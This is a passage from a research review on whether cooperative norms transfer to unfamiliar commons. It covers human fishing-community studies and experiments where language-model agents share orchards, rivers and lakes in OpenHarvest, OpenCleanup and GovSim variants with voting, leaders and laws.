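Self-defence or a lucky choice of partners explains most of this evidence at least as well as a transferred norm does. A better test would give a group two strangers with similar harvests, one careful and one careless, and record which one the group shot more often. Researchers could then replace the residents one at a time and see whether newcomers learned to spare thin patches and to punish agents that didn't. They should also measure the strangers' rewards, as Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2021. In the games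 that team examined, strangers generally earned more alongside group-rewarded agents than alongside selfish ones.

Researchers still use Melting Pot's bots to test agents with new partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses three of these bots in a cooperative mining game, where agents have no stock to preserve.

### Norms that people carry with them

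People sometimes keep cooperating in situations far less familiar than a new map. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) compared two neighbouring fishing societies in Brazil. Fishermen by the sea have to work in groups, while those on a lake usually fish alone. The sea fishermen trusted others more, cooperated more and coordinated better as a group.

Gneezy and colleagues argue that people internalise norms that first arise from a practical need. Crew members who haul in a net together have to be able to rely on one another, and they may go on relying on other people after they leave the boat. But nobody assigned fishermen to the sea or the lake at random, so another difference between the two societies could contribute to the result.

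*Where do social preferences come from?* (2015) studies fishermen who work in teams and regularly have to divide an unpredictable catch. Those whose teams had stronger sharing norms also tended to share more in a laboratory experiment. The link was stronger among fishermen who had been exposed to a norm for longer, which suggests that they learned it at work instead of choosing a team that suited them. The link could also be stronger in this group because fishermen who disliked their team's way of sharing had left.

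Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play repeated games under conditions that favoured or discouraged cooperation. Everyone then played the same one-off games. People from the cooperative conditions were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect came mainly from people who tended to rely on intuition, so it looks more like a habit than a calculation.

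This resembles what may have happened in HarvestPatch, where agents kept to a pattern they had learned even when it put them at a disadvantage with new partners. But the participants in *Habits of Virtue* carried over both generosity and a greater readiness to punish selfish behaviour towards others. People who show restraint are much harder for strangers to exploit if they are also willing to enforce it.

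People also carry over bad habits. Those who had played under conditions that discouraged cooperation cooperated less afterwards, even in games where their earlier partners could no longer affect them. A fisher who learned to race others for fish on one lake may therefore do the same on a lake where people have been limiting their catch.

These three studies measured trust, sharing and cooperation, not how people harvest an unfamiliar commons. Those behaviors may help people manage a commons but don't guarantee that they will leave enough of the resource to regrow. For a closer comparison with agents, researchers could randomly assign people to train on one token field or many, then put each person among four strangers on a new field. They could record which tokens people spare, whom they punish and how long their habits last when others take advantage of them.

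## Language-model agents in unfamiliar commons

Like people, large language models bring habits to a new commons, because they are trained on an enormous body of human writing. That writing covers fishing quotas, overgrazed pastures and household arguments about taking out the rubbish. A Harvest learner, by contrast, begins by moving at random and has to learn even that apples are worth collecting.

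Reinforcement learners adapt by changing the weights of their neural networks as they play, while a language-model agent's weights normally stay fixed. A program describes the situation to the model in words, and the model replies with an action. Anything the agent needs to remember must be included in the next text it receives, as a record of past harvests or as notes it wrote for itself.

Experiments with language-model agents test transfer, meaning whether a model applies norms it absorbed from text to a new commons. Because the model already has those norms, the experiments can't show how restraint develops from nothing. The commons also needs to be unfamiliar. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, point out that a model told the exact payoff of each action may simply retrieve a cooperative strategy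 from its training.

### An orchard with hidden rules

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) made Harvest unfamiliar in *OpenSocialJax* by hiding some of its rules. Their version, OpenHarvest, has six patches of apples in up to five colours. Each apple passes through three stages (unripe, ripe and over-ripe) before it rots. For each colour, one stage is worth 1 point, another 0.5 and another 0.25, and agents learn the order only by eating. On one map, a cyan apple was worth most when unripe and least when ripe. The stage at which an apple is eaten also affects how fast that spot regrows, and this order is hidden too. Each colour has six possible orders for points and six for regrowth, so five colours allow 36⁵ sets of rules, or about 60 million.

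The agents' instructions explained Harvest's most important rule, the regrowth rule, including that a patch eaten bare yields nothing for the rest of the trial. If the orchard dies, ignorance of this rule can't be the reason.

Each agent sees the squares around it and chooses one action at a time. It can't talk to the others, but it can fire a beam that sends another agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. A program keeps a factual record of what the agent ate, the reward it got for eating, and what it saw others do. The agent also writes its own notes, which it condenses into a short list of lessons after each trial. The record and the lessons carry over to the next trial, so these agents, unlike the original Harvest learners, can remember how particular rivals behaved, as players in a repeated game can.

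Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, and each model did this on three configurations, or "seeds".

No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. That standard is slightly unfair, because the agents could see the step count and leftover apples were worth nothing, so even a well-run team would pick everything just before the end. But the GPT models and the open models stripped the orchard early in every trial and did not make it last longer with experience. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept theirs productive for much longer.

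In this table, the last column is an estimate that divides each agent's points by its points per apple.

| Model | Payoffs known after five trials | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Points per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13 |
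| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 14 |

DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the hidden payoffs as Claude's did, but still ate more than half their apples too early. Claude's agents earned 63% more than Gemma's while eating only about 18% more apples, so most of their advantage came from picking apples at the right stage. An agent that waits for an apple to become more valuable mainly benefits itself, although the unpicked apple also helps nearby apples regrow.

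### Giving up on restraint

Claude's agents quickly formed a rule of restraint. After the first trial, one recorded that it and another agent had eaten a cyan patch bare, and added the lesson "Never take the last 3 of a patch."

The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile, because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would strip the patches anyway.

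Small lapses may be enough to start this. If each of five agents spares a thin patch nine times out of ten, all five spare it only 59% of the time. The agents can't explain a lapse or promise to do better, so each one sees only that somebody took the apples it had left. When it responds by eating faster, the others see it take apples they had left.

Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a mixed team with GPT-6-Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. This team depleted the orchard as fast as the other models had among themselves. Claude's agent soon noted that "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the others.

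### Why one cleaner can be enough

The same five models did better in the companion game, OpenCleanup, where apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Its hidden rules are about tools. An agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order, and has to find out which pairs work on each kind of waste.

In the mixed team, Claude's agent kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew over the trials while DeepSeek's and Qwen's agents almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. Because it did more of the cleaning, Claude's agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the agents that did the least cleaning gained the most.

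Four greedy agents can cancel one agent's restraint but not its cleaning. If one agent leaves an apple on a tree, the next agent to pass can take it. But waste returns only slowly to a stretch of river that an agent has cleaned, and eating apples doesn't add any.

The incentives differ as well. Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams using teams of GPT-6-Luna agents, telling some to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more however many of the others cooperated, so the game had both the greed and the fear of a Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenCleanup had only the greed, as in Chicken. An agent among four cooperators earned more by being selfish, but because no one can eat until someone cleans, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish group.

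The earlier SocialJax experiments had found fear without greed in Harvest. But their cooperators had trained on a shared reward until they could harvest the apples sustainably, while GPT-6-Luna's cooperators were only told to care about the group. A Schelling diagram depends on the policies used to produce it as well as on the game.

Agents that are willing to clean don't always divide the work fairly or stably. In teams where every agent ran the same model, fewer agents tended to do the cleaning over the trials. For Claude and Gemma, the total amount of cleaning stayed high, which suggests specialisation. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in total and earned less, which looks like free-riding. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another agent running the same model cleared 49 squares of waste and ate no apples.

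Three configurations per game is a very small sample of the tens of millions possible, and the five trials on each are not independent, because the agents carry lessons forward. Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the second-trial peak and the order of the lower-scoring models, whose results are close together, might not hold for other configurations.

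### GovSim: a lake with time to talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier test, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which gave language-model agents a simpler commons and let them discuss it. Five agents share a lake like the plentiful one in the scarcity example. It holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each monthly harvest double, up to that limit. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

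The sustainable catch is again 10 tons each. If the agents take 12 each from a full lake, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The same catch then leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, less than the 60 tons the agents would take in the third month. Two more versions of the game use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

The researchers ran each model five times in each version and counted the runs that lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, lasting 12 months in 53.3% of its runs (eight out of 15). Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, Qwen-110B 20% and GPT-4 6.7%. The other models in the main comparison never lasted 12 months, and several always emptied the resource in the first month.

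Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everybody could take before the stock declined, survival rose by four months on average. They present this as a moral prompt, in the spirit of asking "What if everybody does that?", but it also gives each agent a limit it would otherwise have to calculate. We can't tell from this result whether the agents had lacked concern for others or just hadn't known the limit.

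Even the stronger models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate. Most of the talk was negotiation or information, and only about 1% was "relational", a category that included excuses and punishment.

Agents may be able to replace some of that talk with a shared way of interpreting the situation. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested GovSim agents that could not communicate. The agents' total gain was 207 when they tried to predict one another's actions, and 400 when they instead worked out a division of labour from the scene and each agent's public label. Learners in Danassis and colleagues' simulated fishery had similarly used a meaningless clock to take turns.

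### What has changed since 2024

Stronger models now sustain the basic lake easily. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run and caught 119.4 tons per agent out of a possible 120. GPT-4o also lasted all 12 months in every run of their test, which used only the lake, the easiest version for models in 2024.

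Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the game as a shared house in which agents must remove accumulating rubbish. The mathematics stayed the same, but most models that had failed at the lake now succeeded. Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one. Some groups discussed a rota, which no group had done at the lake. The models' training data presumably includes a great deal about sharing chores, and a norm learned in that setting doesn't automatically transfer to a fishery with the same mathematics.

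The table gives results for groups that mix DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, which tends to overfish in the first month. These results show how far discussion can protect the lake from a member that overfishes.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Months survived (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a stock of 100 in the first month and the other four take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, so the group still has a stock to manage when it talks. If four agents take 20 tons each and the fifth takes 10, only 10 tons remain. The careful agents did persuade the careless ones to cut back, but the agents talk only after the first harvest, which may be too late. Even a majority of good models doesn't guarantee success, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months.

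Groups cope less well with a deliberately selfish newcomer. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle down, then added one whose only goal was its own profit. The share of runs that lasted to the end fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after discussions with the others.

### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) later added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Candidates write harvest policies, and voters choose between them. The four candidates are instructed to be altruistic, "prosocial" (aiming for the group's benefit), individualistic or competitive, and some groups lean toward one end of this range. The candidate with the most votes sets the policy for the next cycle and reports on the harvest, but every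 agent still decides its own catch.

Each game lasts six cycles, and the fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each harvest. Across 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more in total. They also did better on average than groups with a fixed leader.

The average for fixed leaders hides large differences, however. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents under instructions to be truthful.

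| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Runs lasting all six cycles | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |

A group that has a prosocial leader does better to keep that leader than to hold elections. Elections mainly protect groups from a competitive leader, who empties the lake almost at once. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

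Voting may not account for all of the gain over leaderless groups, which had only agents with neutral instructions. In the groups with voting, four of the eight agents are candidates, and the altruistic and prosocial candidates fish lightly. In the balanced GPT-4o groups, these candidates took about 4.7 units per cycle, below the 6.25 that each agent could take on average from a full lake without depleting it. Groups whose candidates leaned altruistic lasted to the end in 90% of runs, compared with 50% for the other two mixtures. A better control would keep the same eight personalities and choose the policy at random.

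### Punishing, imitating and voting on limits

Gupta and colleagues removed the open discussion and gave agents other ways to influence one another. Ten agents fish in a lake that holds 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. Each agent must eat a fixed amount every round, and a run ends when the fish run out or the first agent starves, so fishing too little can end a run as well as fishing too much.

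If *R* fish remain after the harvest, the next stock is

*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/300).

The lake is most productive at 150 fish. In the "harsh" setting, where *r* is 0.2, it can then supply 15 fish per round, or 1.5 each. In the "rich" setting, where *r* is 0.6, it can supply 4.5 each.

The agents don't receive a formula for their payoffs. After fishing, each can choose one other agent to punish. Each agent sees how hard the others fished and how well they did, updates its strategy in words, and proposes a rule for the community. The agents then vote on the proposals, and everyone sees the winning rule in the next round. Early rules could be badly wrong. In the rich setting, one DeepSeek-R1 group first endorsed full effort for everybody, then cut it to 0.6 by round 10.

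The researchers ran seven models ten times in each condition, for up to 50 rounds, and then removed imitation, voting or both for three of the models. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. Groups that started with selfish strategies and could vote but not imitate lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than groups that could do both.

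Imitation can do harm because the agent that fishes hardest catches the most at first. An agent with an effort of 0.9 catches three times as much as one with 0.3, and by the time the stock declines, the others may have copied it. A shared rule gives the agents something else to follow, but the benefit depends on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

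Punishment is the least well-tested part. Gupta and colleagues switched it off only in a separate simulation with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then declined faster. The language-model agents could punish in every condition, so their runs don't show how much punishment helped. Punishing also cost the punisher nothing in the listed settings, which removes the usual reason to leave it to others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a public-goods experiment by Piedrahita et al. in which models built for extended reasoning opted out of costly punishment and free-rode more.

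### Laws that bind

Faulkner's leaders could only recommend a catch, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents on a GovSim lake write laws as short computer programs that can do things such as cap catches or expel a member. Software checks each proposal, the agents vote, and the laws that pass take effect automatically.

On the plentiful lake, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. Each figure covers 40 runs by eight fairly recent models, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the harshest lake, which can't feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

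Across all the lakes, the agents often proposed expelling someone but seldom agreed to it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. The researchers also replayed a vote on a single law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A vote on a harvest rule may depend as much on what the voters are shown as on what they value.

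A treasury worked better than laws alone. When communities started with 100 units in the treasury, 27.5% of those on the harshest lake avoided starvation, mostly by redistributing the units and keeping all five members.

### Which conditions recur

Partners matter as much here as they did for reinforcement learners. Claude's lone agent in the orchard was in much the same position as the broadly trained agent among narrowly trained ones in HarvestPatch, or the group-rewarded agents that met strangers in Melting Pot. In all three cases, the agents' cooperative habits worked well with similar agents but left them vulnerable to others. Local regrowth again failed to protect the apples when no agent could reliably keep the others out of a patch.

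Scarcity also hurts both kinds of agent, as the failing lakes show. The effect of group size is harder to separate from that of scarcity. Willis and colleagues found in simulations that strategies written by language models did worse in large groups. Faulkner and colleagues also found lower scores with 20 agents than with eight, but the lake was no bigger, so each agent had less than half as much to take. With 20 GPT-4.1 agents, leaderless groups emptied the lake in the first cycle every time, while 90% of groups with elected leaders lasted all six cycles.

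The strongest models have little difficulty discovering restraint. Claude's agents had a workable rule after one trial and abandoned it because of what the others did, which is a problem of incentives and trust. Weaker models still have something of a learning problem. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside a group, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

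Memory did not help in the way repeated-game theory would suggest. Claude's agents could recognise who was stripping the patches, but they responded by eating faster, which punished careful and careless agents alike. One agent in the mixed team responded more precisely by shooting the agent it had identified as the "main stripper", then noted that doing so once or twice had not stopped it. This is closer to a sanction than anything in the 2017 experiment, because the shooter chose its target for what that target had done to the orchard. But the evidence is a single note, and a 12-step pause is a light penalty in a 400-step trial.

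GovSim agents can reach agreements by talking, but reinforcement learners in Harvest can't. OpenHarvest agents can't talk either, but their game also has hidden rules, movement and a beam, so we can't be sure that they failed because they couldn't talk. Letting them talk briefly between trials would test this. Five copies of Claude that had each written down a version of the same rule could then learn that the others had written it too.
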